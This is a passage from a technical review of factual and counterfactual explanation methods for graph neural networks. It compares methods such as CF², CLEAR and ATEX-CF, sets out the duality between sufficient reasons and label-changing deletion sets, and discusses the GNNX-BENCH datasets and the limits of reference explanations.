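$$\mathcal{L}_{same}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}_G|}\sum_{h_i\in\mathcal{H}_G}\sigma\left(-B_i(G)\,B_i(G_\theta)\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{opp}=\min_{h_i\in\mathcal{H}_G}\sigma\left(B_i(G)\,B_i(G'_\theta)\right)$$

$\mathcal{H}_G$ is the set of boundaries around the region of $G$, and $B_i$ is $w\cdot x+b$ evaluated at a graph's vector. This value is positive on one side of boundary $i$ and negative on the other, so the product of two graphs' values is positive if they lie on the same side. $\mathcal{L}_{same}$ is an average, so it is low only if the explanation stays on the same side of all the boundaries. $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ is a minimum, so it is low if the residual graph crosses at least one of them. The last two terms are GNNExplainer's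 penalties on size and on weights near 0.5.

Crossing a boundary doesn't guarantee a new prediction, because one class can have several regions and the residual graph may fall in another region of the same class. So each counterfactual has to be checked with the base model.

After training, RCExplainer discards the boundaries and runs only the small network, selecting edges with weights above 0.5. Bajaj and colleagues found that this takes 0.01 seconds per molecule, compared with 4.6 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer. They also describe a version for node classification, but GNNX-BENCH tests RCExplainer's counterfactuals only for graph classification.

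### CF² and the weight α

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, argue that factual and counterfactual reasoning each go wrong alone. A factual search may keep edges it doesn't need, since the whole graph is always sufficient. A counterfactual search may remove only a few bonds of a nitro group on a benzene ring, which is enough to break the pattern but not to show what the pattern was. Their method, CF², learns one mask $M$ for each input and scores it in both ways:

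$$\min_M\ \lVert M\rVert_1+\lambda\left(\alpha L_f+(1-\alpha)L_c\right)$$

$$L_f=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\gamma+P(\hat y_s\mid A\odot M)-P(\hat y\mid A\odot M)\right)$$

$$L_c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\gamma+P(\hat y\mid A-A\odot M)-P(\hat y_s\mid A-A\odot M)\right)$$

$\hat y$ is the original class, $\hat y_s$ is the most probable other class, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With the margin $\gamma$ at 0.5, $L_f$ is zero if the original class leads by at least 0.5 when the model receives only the masked edges, and $L_c$ is zero if the other class leads by at least 0.5 when those edges are removed. The first term, the complexity term, sums the mask weights. The formulas omit the mask over node features, which CF² can learn in the same way.

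The small graph shows what $\alpha$ does. The table gives the CF² loss for different sets of edges, with $\lambda=20$ and each edge counted once:

| Edges in the mask | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=0.6$ | $\alpha=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| $v$–$p$ | 1.8 | 11.5 | 26.2 |
| $v$–$p$ and $v$–$q$ | 21.2 | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| $v$–$p$ and one outer edge | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| $v$–$p$, $v$–$q$ and one outer edge | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

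At $\alpha=1$ the best mask is $v$–$p$, the smallest set that preserves the prediction. At $\alpha=0$ it is $v$–$p$ and $v$–$q$. Deleting these two edges changes the prediction, but keeping only them doesn't preserve it, as the earlier example showed. At $\alpha=0.6$, the value Tan and colleagues use, the best mask is $v$–$p$ and an outer edge. This mask preserves the prediction when kept and changes it when deleted, though by slightly less than the required margin.

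The output is therefore a list of edges to keep when $\alpha=1$ and a list of edges to delete when $\alpha=0$. RCExplainer's weight works the same way, so Kosan and colleagues can include both methods in the factual and counterfactual comparisons.

GNNX-BENCH runs CF² only at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. On BA-Shapes and a subset of the mutagenicity data, Tan and colleagues found that every value in between gave better explanations than either of these. Using only the two extremes is reasonable for testing one ability at a time, but a poor score in that test is little evidence of how well CF² performs when used as intended.

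The table also shows how the complexity term can dominate the objective. At $\alpha=0$, the objective is about $1.5\lambda$ for an empty mask and 2 for the best counterfactual. If $\lambda$ is below about 1.3, deleting nothing minimizes the objective, whatever $\alpha$ is meant to achieve. Tan and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each dataset, from 20 for NCI1 to 1,000 for the mutagenicity subset. They did not test Tree-Grid, where CF² almost never found a counterfactual in GNNX-BENCH, so anyone running CF² on that dataset has to choose $\lambda$ without their guidance.

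### CLEAR: generating the whole graph

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CLEAR*, use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compresses its input into a random vector and rebuilds it from there. The encoder takes the graph $G$ and a desired class $Y^*$ and returns a distribution over vectors $Z$. The decoder takes a sample of $Z$, together with $Y^*$, and returns node features and a probability for every possible edge. CLEAR then draws each edge at random with its probability, so repeated draws give several counterfactuals for one input. With $\eta$ for the weight on the prediction, the loss is

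$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_Q\left[d(G,G^{CF})+\eta\,\ell\left(f(G^{CF}),Y^*\right)\right]+\mathrm{KL}\left(Q(Z\mid G,Y^*)\,\Vert\,P(Z\mid G,Y^*)\right)$$

The distance $d$ compares edges and features with those of the input, and $\ell$ is the error in reaching the desired class. The last term keeps the encoder's distribution $Q$ close to a simpler distribution $P$, which the method learns for each class. The paper writes $\alpha$ for $\eta$, but this weight does not control the balance between factual and counterfactual reasoning.

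The full version of CLEAR adds an auxiliary variable, such as a time index, to both distributions. Ma and colleagues want edits to respect cause and effect. In their example, a research team whose grant application failed should collaborate more, which would also improve the team's culture. A counterfactual that changes the number of collaborations should then change the culture feature too, even if the base model ignores that feature. They would prefer this larger edit, but a benchmark that counts edits would penalise it.

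Drawing every edge separately also makes small edits hard to produce. A graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges has 275 pairs of nodes without an edge. If the decoder gives each of these pairs only a 5% chance of an edge, the new graph has about 14 extra edges on average. This is probably one reason CLEAR's counterfactuals are so large in GNNX-BENCH, where they average between 17 and more than 200 edits. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo (2023) point out in *Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations* that the decoder may also return the nodes in a different order. Counting edits then requires matching the nodes of the two graphs, and exact matching is intractable for large graphs.

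### How many edits there are

A graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges allows $m$ single deletions and

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}-m$$

single additions. For 25 nodes and 25 edges, that is 25 deletions and 275 additions. With exactly two edits, an explainer that only deletes has 300 options, and one that can also add has 44,850. For $K$ edits the number grows roughly as $n^{2K}$, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *D4Explainer*, note. In their comparative study, Villia and colleagues include a baseline that tries every combination of up to two deletions and two additions until the prediction changes. On a graph of this size it may have to run the base model about 12.4 million times.

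Allowing edge additions as well as deletions enlarges the search space, and allowing changes to node features enlarges it again. Enlarging the space can't make the smallest counterfactual bigger, and some inputs have a counterfactual only in the larger space. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, give the example of a base model that approves a loan if the applicant's income is above 5 and the applicant has more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the model rejects her. Deleting edges can't get her approved, but adding one connection can. Similarly, no deletion can turn a graph without a cycle into one with a cycle.

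So a method with more permitted edits has an easier task if its search is good enough to benefit from them, but it also has more ways to produce an unrealistic graph. In a molecule whose atoms already have all the bonds they can form, all 275 additions are chemically invalid.

### Choosing which edges to add

The newer methods differ mainly in how they find useful additions among so many.

#### D4Explainer

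D4Explainer, by Chen and colleagues, uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. During training, it randomly adds and deletes edges over many steps until only noise is left. A neural network takes one of the noisy graphs, the original node features and the noise level, and returns an edge probability for every pair of nodes. The method samples a new graph from these probabilities. One part of the loss rewards rebuilding the original graph. The other part, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the base model's probability for the original class, rewards a changed prediction. Chen and colleagues rely on the first part to keep the results typical of the dataset, but it measures closeness to the input graph, so anything the network learns about what is typical has to come from being trained on many graphs.

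#### RSGG-CE

Prado-Romero and colleagues train two networks against each other. A generator receives graphs of one class and returns a number between −1 and 1 for every pair of nodes, and the method adds these numbers to the adjacency matrix. A negative number weakens an existing edge, and a positive one can create a new edge. A discriminator learns to distinguish the resulting graphs from real graphs of the other class, while the generator learns to produce graphs that the discriminator classifies as real. The loss also includes a term that depends on whether the base model's prediction changes, because otherwise the generator could leave the graph unchanged.

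To explain a new graph, RSGG-CE samples the existing edges first and then the missing ones. It queries the base model after sampling each missing edge and stops as soon as the prediction changes. This order favours keeping or deleting existing edges over adding new ones. If no sample changes the prediction, RSGG-CE returns the input unchanged, which a benchmark must count as a failure, not as a counterfactual of size zero.

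#### GIST

Most methods start with the input graph and edit it until the prediction changes. *Graph Inverse Style Transfer for Counterfactual Explainability* (Prenkaj, Zaradoukas and Kasneci, 2025) introduces GIST, which starts with a known graph that the base model assigns to another class and learns to move it back towards the input while keeping it in that class. GIST tries to preserve the known graph's node features and edges (its "content") while matching the input's "style". Style here means the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix computed from the graph's edges and node degrees. These eigenvalues summarise properties such as how well connected the graph is. If an eigenvalue is 0.4 for the input and 0.8 for the known graph, a style halfway between them has an eigenvalue of 0.6.

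The proof that eigenvalues mix this simply assumes that the two Laplacians commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. The Laplacians of two arbitrary graphs rarely do. Different graphs can also have identical eigenvalues, so a close match in style doesn't imply few edits, and Villia and colleagues describe GIST's explanations as large. RCExplainer is missing from the GIST comparison because its official code needs proprietary Huawei packages and the version in the GNNX-BENCH code didn't support several of the datasets.

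#### XPlore

*Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis et al., 2026) extends CF-GNNExplainer with a method called XPlore. CF-GNNExplainer can't add edges because it multiplies each adjacency entry $A_{ij}$ by a mask entry $P_{ij}$. For a missing edge, $A_{ij}$ is 0, so changing $P_{ij}$ has no effect and its gradient is 0. XPlore instead starts with a complete graph, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, and stores the original edges in the mask, so gradient descent can add or remove any edge.

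XPlore starts its mask at 1 for existing edges and 0 for missing ones, adds a little random noise, and keeps every edge whose mask value has a sigmoid of at least 0.5. The sigmoid of 0 is exactly 0.5, so if one follows the published formula, the noise switches on about half of the missing edges at the start. Users can prevent this with an optional matrix of offsets that makes particular edges more or less likely.

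XPlore also multiplies each node feature by a learned number. A feature of 0 stays 0 whatever the multiplier, which is the same weakness that De Sanctis and colleagues removed for edges. If a list of zeros with a single 1 encodes an atom's chemical element, XPlore can raise or lower the value for carbon but can't turn carbon into nitrogen.

#### ATEX-CF

Zhang and colleagues shorten the list of additions in advance by taking candidates from GOttack, an adversarial attack (a method for finding small changes that make a model fail). Candidates for deletion come from the neighbourhood of the node in question, out to one step more than the number of layers in the base model. Each candidate gets a number between −1 and 1. A number above 0.5 means "add", one below −0.5 means "delete", and anything in between means "leave alone". Only the candidates with the largest absolute values count, up to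 five by default.

ATEX-CF's loss has three parts, which favour a changed prediction, few edits and plausibility. The plausibility part penalises changes in how densely a node's neighbours connect to each other and relative changes in degree. Before weighting, one new edge adds a degree penalty of 0.25 for a node with three edges and 0.01 for a node with 99. Finally, ATEX-CF removes edits one by one, starting with the least important, as long as the prediction stays changed.

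#### DR-CFGNN

*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) presents DR-CFGNN, a method that edits a graph in two stages. It first runs SubgraphX to find a factual explanation and deletes some or none of that explanation's edges. It then completes the graph using a link predictor, a network trained to estimate which edges are missing. The predictor also receives a class label, which is the graph's true class during training and the class the user wants to reach afterwards. DR-CFGNN adds combinations of the most probable edges and checks the results with the base model.

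A formula with separate settings for deletions and additions determines how many edits to try. In one illustrated setting, one deletion is over five times as likely as none or two, and three is the most likely number of additions. Such settings suit a dataset whose classes differ by about that many edges, which the user has to know beforehand. The link predictor is fast once trained, but SubgraphX still has to run its slow search on every new graph. An optional first step removes improbable edges from the input if that leaves the prediction unchanged. Those removals should also count as edits, since the explanation is for the original graph.

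### The same budget, but different edits

| Method | Permitted edits | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | delete edges | new optimisation |
| RCExplainer | delete edges | one pass of a trained network |
| CF² | delete edges, mask features | new optimisation |
| CLEAR | add and delete edges, change features | sampling from a trained network |
| D4Explainer | add and delete edges | sampling from a trained network |
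| RSGG-CE | add and delete edges, change features | sampling from a trained network |
| GIST | add and delete edges, change features | moving back from a known graph |
| XPlore | add and delete edges, rescale features | new optimisation |
| ATEX-CF | delete nearby edges, add edges from a shortlist | new optimisation |
| DR-CFGNN | add and delete edges | SubgraphX search, then a trained network |

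In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues allow every method five edits, but CF-GNNExplainer can only delete edges, while ATEX-CF can also add them. In a separate experiment on Cora with a budget of 20, ATEX-CF reached a misclassification rate (their measure of how often an edit succeeds) of 0.70 when additions and deletions counted equally against the budget. The rate fell to 0.42 when each addition counted as 21, which ruled additions out. The average number of edits was 1.78 in both cases. Much of an advantage over a deletion-only method could therefore come from the permitted edits rather than a better search, so a comparison with CF-GNNExplainer should include ATEX-CF's deletion-only result.

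## How a subgraph and an edit relate, and what can be put on one scale

Size counts kept edges for a factual explanation and edits for a counterfactual one. Comparing the two numbers doesn't work, even though both look like measures of how concise an explanation is. An example with known answers shows why.

### Two rings, two classifiers

Suppose a graph contains two separate rings, A and B, with six edges each, and some other edges that don't affect its label. The rings are motifs, small patterns on which a label depends, and removing any edge from a ring destroys it. An "either-ring" classifier labels a graph positive if at least one ring is intact, and a "both-rings" classifier does so only if both are. Both classifiers label the full graph positive.

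For the either-ring classifier, the smallest factual explanation is one whole ring, which has 6 edges. Changing the label takes 2 deletions, because both rings must be broken. For the both-rings classifier, a factual explanation needs all 12 ring edges, and deleting any one of them changes the label.

| Classifier | Smallest factual explanation | Number of that size | Smallest deletion set | Number of that size |
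|---|---|---|---|---|
| either ring | 6 edges | 2 | 2 edges | 36 |
| both rings | 12 edges | 1 | 1 edge | 12 |

The same pattern holds with more rings. If a classifier requires $t$ intact rings out of $k$, the smallest factual explanation has $6t$ edges and the smallest deletion set has $k-t+1$. Raising $t$ therefore makes the explanation larger and the deletion set smaller, although the graph hasn't changed.

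Every explanation in the table is perfect of its kind, so the gaps in size between 6 and 2 and between 12 and 1 don't show that one explainer is better than another. Factual size measures how much of the graph is enough for the label, while counterfactual size measures the smallest edit that changes the label. Ranking the two kinds together by size would put the counterfactual explainers first for both classifiers, however well the factual ones had done.

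### Sufficient reasons and deletion sets

The two kinds of explanation are still closely related. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this for classifiers whose input is a list of features, in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. Their abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Their contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing only those features can change the prediction. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one element of each set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any element would make it miss a set.

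Their proof rests on a theory of diagnosis that Reiter published in 1987. For graphs in which the only edits are deletions, a direct proof takes a few lines. Let $E$ be the edges of the input graph, and let $\Phi(S)$ be the label when only the edges in $S$ are present and all nodes stay in place. Call $S$ robustly sufficient if every graph between $S$ and the input keeps the label, that is, if $\Phi(T)=\Phi(E)$ whenever $S\subseteq T\subseteq E$. Call a set of edges $D$ label-changing if $\Phi(E\setminus D)\neq\Phi(E)$. Then

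$$S\text{ is robustly sufficient}\iff S\cap D\neq\emptyset\ \text{ for every label-changing } D$$

Suppose that $S$ contains no edge of some label-changing set $D$. Then $E\setminus D$ contains all of $S$, so it lies between $S$ and $E$, but it has a different label. Hence $S$ is not robustly sufficient. Conversely, suppose that $S$ is not robustly sufficient. Then some $T$ between $S$ and $E$ has a different label, so $D=E\setminus T$ is a label-changing set that contains no edge of $S$. The proof assumes nothing about how deletions affect the model's output.

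A robustly sufficient set that contains no smaller robustly sufficient set is a sufficient reason, which logicians also call a prime implicant. The sufficient reasons are, by the result above, exactly the minimal hitting sets of the label-changing sets.

For the other direction, take any set of edges $D$. It misses some sufficient reason exactly when $E\setminus D$ contains one. This is equivalent to $E\setminus D$ being robustly sufficient, meaning that deleting any part of $D$ leaves the label unchanged. So $D$ meets every sufficient reason exactly when it contains a set whose deletion changes the label. Deleting all of $D$ need not change the label, because in some models deleting further edges restores the original one. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls a set like $D$, which may include unnecessary edges, a "weak contrastive explanation".

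The result holds for both classifiers. For the either-ring classifier, the smallest label-changing sets are the 36 pairs with one edge from each ring. If $S$ lacks an edge $a$ of ring A and an edge $b$ of ring B, it misses the pair $\{a,b\}$. A hitting set must therefore contain all 6 edges of at least one ring. For the both-rings classifier, each of the 12 ring edges is a label-changing set by itself, so a hitting set must contain all 12.

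*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the duality also implies that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. In the example, these features are the same 12 edges for both classifiers. The full collections of factual and counterfactual explanations therefore cover the same parts of the graph, but an explainer normally returns only one member of a collection. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all explanations for tree-based models on six tabular datasets, and on the German credit data they found an average of 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations per input. The contrastive ones tended to be smaller, often just one feature. Small counterfactuals are thus partly a consequence of the definition, so an explainer should not get full credit for producing them.

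In principle, a factual explanation can be assembled from enough counterfactuals by finding a minimum hitting set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this problem is NP-hard, but that modern solvers can handle it in practice, often faster than searching for a minimum explanation directly. But a few counterfactuals are not enough. If the only known one is the pair $\{a,b\}$, then $a$ alone is a hitting set, and keeping only that edge preserves neither ring. The minimum hitting set of an incomplete list gives only a lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient reason.

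The duality also holds only if the counterfactual can lead to any other label. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that it fails if the user asks for a particular one. If a set overlaps every deletion set that leads to class 2, deletions outside it can't produce class 2, but they might still produce class 3. This matters on BA-Shapes, which has four classes, but not on datasets with two.

### Where the link breaks

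The duality concerns robust sufficiency, but the factual definition in GNNX-BENCH requires only that the subgraph alone keep the prediction. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, examined what such a definition misses in networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction. They expect their findings to apply to many separate explainers too, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. They call the smallest subgraph that keeps the original prediction a "trivial explanation" and compare it with prime implicants.

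The two agree when the classifier detects a motif, as both ring classifiers do, because a motif that is present in the subgraph is also present in every larger graph. The two disagree when the classifier labels a graph positive if no node is isolated. On a triangle with nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$, the edge $a$–$b$ with its two endpoints is a trivial explanation. But deleting the other two edges from the triangle isolates $c$ and changes the label, and the explanation contains neither deleted edge. The prime implicants have two edges, and any two edges of the triangle include at least one edge from every label-changing set.

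This disagreement depends on whether nodes that lose all their edges stay in the graph. The single edge passes the test because $c$ disappears along with its edges. If $c$ stayed without edges, the label would already be negative. A benchmark therefore has to state whether it keeps isolated nodes, and apply the same rule to factual and counterfactual explanations.

Trivial explanations can also fail to distinguish two models. Azzolin and colleagues compare the no-isolated-node classifier with one that labels a graph positive if it has any edge. Whenever both classifiers output "positive", they have the same trivial explanations, which are the individual edges. Their counterfactuals differ on the triangle, where changing the first classifier's output takes two deletions, enough to isolate a node, and changing the second's takes three, because every edge must be removed.

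Keeping all the nodes doesn't restore the link if the network is not monotone, that is, if adding edges can remove a label. In the small graph used earlier to show the effect of cutting a soft mask, $v$–$p$ alone was sufficient, but adding $v$–$q$ changed the label. So the single edge $v$–$p$ passes the benchmark's test, but it shares no edge with one label-changing set, the three outer edges. The smallest robustly sufficient sets have two edges, $v$–$p$ and any one of the outer edges. In a monotone model the subgraph test would be enough, because adding edges to the subgraph could not remove the label. Trained networks aren't guaranteed to be monotone, and Kosan and colleagues found that sufficiency sometimes falls as explanations grow, which suggests that theirs were not.

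Checking robust sufficiency takes a lot of computation because every subset of the remaining edges gives another graph to test. A 10-edge explanation of a protein graph with 73 edges would require testing about $9\times10^{18}$ graphs, so a benchmark could only test a sample. Robust explanations may also be too large to read. For the no-isolated-node classifier, they must include an edge at every node, so they grow with the graph.

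Azzolin and colleagues compare both notions with a third, faithfulness, which combines sufficiency and necessity under many random deletions. An explanation has maximum sufficiency if it contains a prime implicant. It has necessity above zero if it intersects every prime implicant of the input, which is the reverse half of the duality. (The printed proposition is stated only for prime implicants inside the explanation, but the proof covers all of them.) For the either-ring classifier, one ring alone has maximum sufficiency and zero necessity. The smallest explanation with maximum sufficiency and some necessity has 7 edges, made up of one whole ring and one edge of the other.

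#### Edges that were not there

Additions have no counterpart in a factual explanation. For example, suppose a classifier labels a graph by whether it contains a ring, and the input is a chain of six nodes. The chain has 5 edges and 10 pairs of nodes with no edge between them. Joining any one of those pairs closes a ring, so each of the 10 possible additions is a counterfactual.

The duality still holds if absent edges also count as features. Adding any one of the ten missing edges changes the label, so a sufficient reason for "no ring" must include all ten absences. These are enough without any of the existing edges, because deleting edges from a chain never creates a ring. A factual explainer can't express this reason because it outputs a subgraph.

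### Deleting in order of importance

Several procedures nevertheless try to put both kinds of explanation on one scale. Nerini and colleagues turn a factual ranking into a series of deletions. Their score, Effective Compactness, deletes edges from the most to the least important and counts how many deletions it takes to change the prediction. With $\hat y$ for the original prediction, $G^{(i)}$ for the graph after $i$ deletions and $E_{rel}$ for the edges that can affect the prediction, the score is

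$$EC=\min\left(\{i\geq1:\Phi(G^{(i)})\neq\hat y\}\cup\{100,\ |E_{rel}|\}\right)$$

A lower score is better. For node features, the procedure replaces values with those of a typical example from another class. It tries one such example for each other class and takes the lowest count. Replacing one feature across all of a node's neighbours counts as a single modification, so even the edge and feature versions of the score are in different units.

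On the either-ring classifier, a factual explainer that correctly identifies ring A ranks its six edges first. Deleting edges in that order leaves ring B intact until the seventh deletion, which changes the label. A method that gives all 12 ring edges the same score and breaks ties at random needs only 2.7 deletions on average, so it does much better even though it doesn't distinguish the rings. A ranking can also fail as a list of edges to keep but succeed as a list of edges to delete, as $v$–$p$ and $v$–$q$ did in the small graph.

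The cap also makes scores hard to compare. Nerini and colleagues stop at 100 deletions because they say nobody can usefully inspect more, and to limit computation. If the prediction never changes, the score is 100 or the number of relevant edges, whichever is smaller. A complete failure on a graph with 30 edges therefore scores 30, which looks better than a success after 40 deletions on a larger graph. In their node-classification tests, GNNExplainer has an average edge score of 42.8. An explainer would average about 43 if it always needed 43 deletions, or if it needed 5 on 60% of inputs and reached the cap on the rest.

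GNNX-BENCH does the opposite and leaves failures out of the average size. On the protein graphs, RCExplainer's average size is 1.0, but it found a counterfactual for only 4% of these graphs. If they all had the average 73 edges and each failure counted as 73, the average would be about 70. Averages computed in these two ways should not be listed side by side. A plot of the share of inputs whose prediction has changed after 1, 2, 3 and more deletions would avoid the problem, because a failure would count as unchanged at every point. Nerini and colleagues leave testing counterfactual explainers to future work.

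### Testing the residual graph

The necessity test is a simpler approach, and Kosan and colleagues ran it with explanations of 1 to 10 edges. A factual explanation that passes the test also works as a counterfactual.

As with the two nitro groups, a correct factual explanation fails this test on the either-ring classifier, so an explainer that is correct on both classifiers scores 0 there and 1 on the both-rings classifier. Passing is also weak evidence of a good counterfactual, because deleting 12 edges gets the same score as deleting one, even when one is enough. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that necessity scores of this kind don't respond to irrelevant edges in the explanation.

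The test doesn't work in reverse either. If we keep only the edges that a counterfactual explainer deleted, two edges remain for the either-ring classifier and one for the both-rings classifier. Neither set contains a ring, so both perfect counterfactuals would fail as factual explanations.

### One explainer at both ends of α

RCExplainer and CF² can be compared with each other as factual explainers at $\alpha=1$ and, separately, as counterfactual explainers at $\alpha=0$. Comparing one method's results across the two settings is not a controlled experiment, even though the method and base model stay the same. If a perfect method returned 6 edges at $\alpha=1$ and 2 at $\alpha=0$, the difference would come from the either-ring classifier.

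GNNX-BENCH also evaluates factual and counterfactual explainers on different sets of graphs. Kosan and colleagues computed the main factual results on the entire dataset, including the graphs used to train the inductive explainers, but computed the counterfactual results only on the test graphs. They also report test-only results for the inductive factual explainers, which are similar. The MUTAG test set has about 19 molecules, so one molecule changes the validity by about five percentage points. Explanation size was also treated differently, because they fixed it for factual explanations but let the counterfactual explainers choose their own.

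*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) ran CF² on five datasets at the usual intermediate setting of 0.6, where CF² looks for one set of edges that passes both the factual and the counterfactual test. If the penalty on size is weak enough, the best set has 7 edges for the either-ring classifier and 12 for the both-rings classifier. These sizes can be compared with those from other methods that aim for both properties, but not with the 2 edges and 1 edge that a purely counterfactual explainer finds for the same two classifiers.

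Some evidence supports a combined score. On all three datasets they checked, Tan and colleagues found that a score combining sufficiency and necessity ranked explainers in the same order as F1 agreement with reference explanations (F1 counts both missing and superfluous edges). In two of these datasets, BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, a node's label depends on the one motif it belongs to, so testing sufficiency by keeping the motif and necessity by deleting it favours the same edges. With two interchangeable motifs, the two tests favour different edges, and the agreement may not hold.

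### When a comparison across families makes sense

A comparison between factual and counterfactual explainers is meaningful if both outputs serve the same purpose. For example, if a user wants the shortest list of deletions that changes a prediction, a factual explainer's ranking can be tested as a deletion order. This works provided that all methods explain the same inputs and base model, may only delete edges and have the same limit on deletions, and that every failure counts against the method. If the counterfactual explainer does better on this test, it is better at finding deletions, but the factual explainer may still be better at finding a part of the graph that is enough for the prediction. Running times can also be compared, but being faster does not make a method better if it does a different job.

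The duality also allows a comparison that doesn't require a common size. If deleting a single edge changes the prediction, that edge belongs to every robustly sufficient explanation. On MUTAG, RCExplainer changed the prediction for 60% of the test molecules, nearly always with one deletion. A benchmark could check whether each factual explainer's subgraph for those molecules contains the deleted edge. If it doesn't, the subgraph is not robustly sufficient, even if it keeps the prediction when tested alone. Containing the edge doesn't prove that the subgraph is robustly sufficient, because some other set of deletions that changes the prediction may lie entirely outside it. The check also works for larger deletion sets, where the subgraph must contain at least one of the deleted edges, and it holds for any model, monotone or not.

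Explanation sizes, by contrast, can be compared only within a family, factual or counterfactual. The same is true of the sufficiency scores in GNNX-BENCH, where higher is better for factual explainers and lower is better for counterfactual ones.

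## Datasets, base models and reference explanations

GNNX-BENCH uses thirteen datasets, five for both factual and counterfactual explainers, four for factual explainers only and four for counterfactual explainers only. The one exception to this split is an appendix that tries three factual explainers on ogbg-molhiv. Most of the datasets therefore allow no comparison between the two families. The counterfactual-only group includes all three node-classification datasets, which are the only ones with reference explanations, meaning subgraphs that a dataset's makers declare to be correct. GNNX-BENCH therefore never scores a factual explainer against a reference.

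The table lists these datasets and two others that are common in the literature. Nodes and edges are averages per graph.

| Dataset | What a graph represents | Graphs | Nodes | Edges | Explainers in GNNX-BENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | random network with "house" motifs | 1 | 700 | 2,050 | counterfactual |
| Tree-Cycles | binary tree with six-node rings | 1 | 871 | 975 | counterfactual |
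| Tree-Grid | binary tree with 3×3 grids | 1 | 1,231 | 1,705 | counterfactual |
| BA-2Motifs | random network with one house or one five-node ring | 1,000 | 25 | 25.5 | not included |
| MUTAG | molecule | 188 | 17.9 | 19.8 | both |
| Mutagenicity | molecule | 4,337 | 30.3 | 30.8 | both |
| AIDS | molecule | 2,000 | 15.7 | 16.2 | both |
| NCI1 | molecule | 4,110 | 29.9 | 32.3 | factual |
| ogbg-molhiv | molecule | 41,127 | 25.5 | 27.5 | counterfactual |
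| BBBP | molecule | 2,039 | 24.1 | 25.4 | not included |
| Proteins | protein | 1,113 | 39.1 | 72.8 | both |
| DD | protein | 1,178 | 284.3 | 715.7 | factual |
| IMDB-B | network of actors | 1,000 | 19.8 | 96.5 | both |
| REDDIT-B | online discussion | 2,000 | 429.6 | 497.8 | factual |
| Graph-SST2 | sentence | 70,042 | 10.2 | 9.2 | factual |

The dataset sizes in the table come from Kosan and colleagues, except those of BA-2Motifs and BBBP, which come from Villia and colleagues. Kosan and colleagues appear to count every edge twice in the node datasets and ogbg-molhiv, so the table gives half their edge counts for these four datasets. For example, they report 4,100 edges for BA-Shapes, while Villia and colleagues report 2,055.

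### What each kind of dataset can test

In the first four datasets, small motifs attached to a larger graph determine the labels, so these datasets can test whether an explainer finds a known pattern. For the molecular datasets, chemists know only some of the causes behind the labels, but chemistry limits which edits are possible. The molecular labels concern mutations in bacteria (MUTAG and Mutagenicity), activity against HIV (AIDS and ogbg-molhiv), effects on cancer cells (NCI1) and passage from the blood into the brain (BBBP).

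The task in Proteins and DD is to predict whether a protein is an enzyme. An edge joins two amino acids less than six ångströms apart, so deleting an edge would mean moving them apart, which in a real protein would change other distances too. The task in IMDB-B is to predict whether a network of actors comes from action films or romances, and in REDDIT-B it is to distinguish question-and-answer threads from other discussions. Researchers can use these four datasets to test whether an explainer works on large or dense graphs, but nobody knows the correct explanations.

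Graph-SST2 turns sentences from film reviews into graphs of words, and the task is to predict whether the sentiment is positive. The dataset has 70,042 graphs and exactly 70,042 more nodes than edges, so if every graph is connected, every graph is a tree and deleting any edge splits it. Each word has 768 numbers that encode its meaning. An explanation made only of edges can reveal little about a prediction that depends mainly on the words.

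A fixed explanation size also covers a different share of the graph on each dataset. Ten edges are more than an average Graph-SST2 sentence has, but they are 62% of the edges in an average AIDS molecule and 1.4% of those in an average DD protein.

### How a reference explanation can mislead

In datasets with planted motifs, the reference explanation is the motif itself. In molecular datasets, it is usually a group of atoms that chemists associate with the label. In both cases, the people who built the dataset know or assume what determined the label, but they don't know what the base model learned. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting a true explanation of a prediction to asking the model what it was thinking.

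Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, describe several ways in which a comparison with a reference can go wrong. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises them:

- The base model may treat one class as the default. On BA-2Motifs, it could answer "ring" unless it finds a house. It then never uses the ring, and an explainer that doesn't return the ring is right.
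- Part of a motif may be enough for the prediction, in which case an explainer has no reason to return the rest.
- A trivial method, such as picking the nearest neighbours, may find the motif without consulting the base model.
- The base model may have learned the task badly, or its architecture may force it to use nodes outside the motif. A low score then says little about the explainer.

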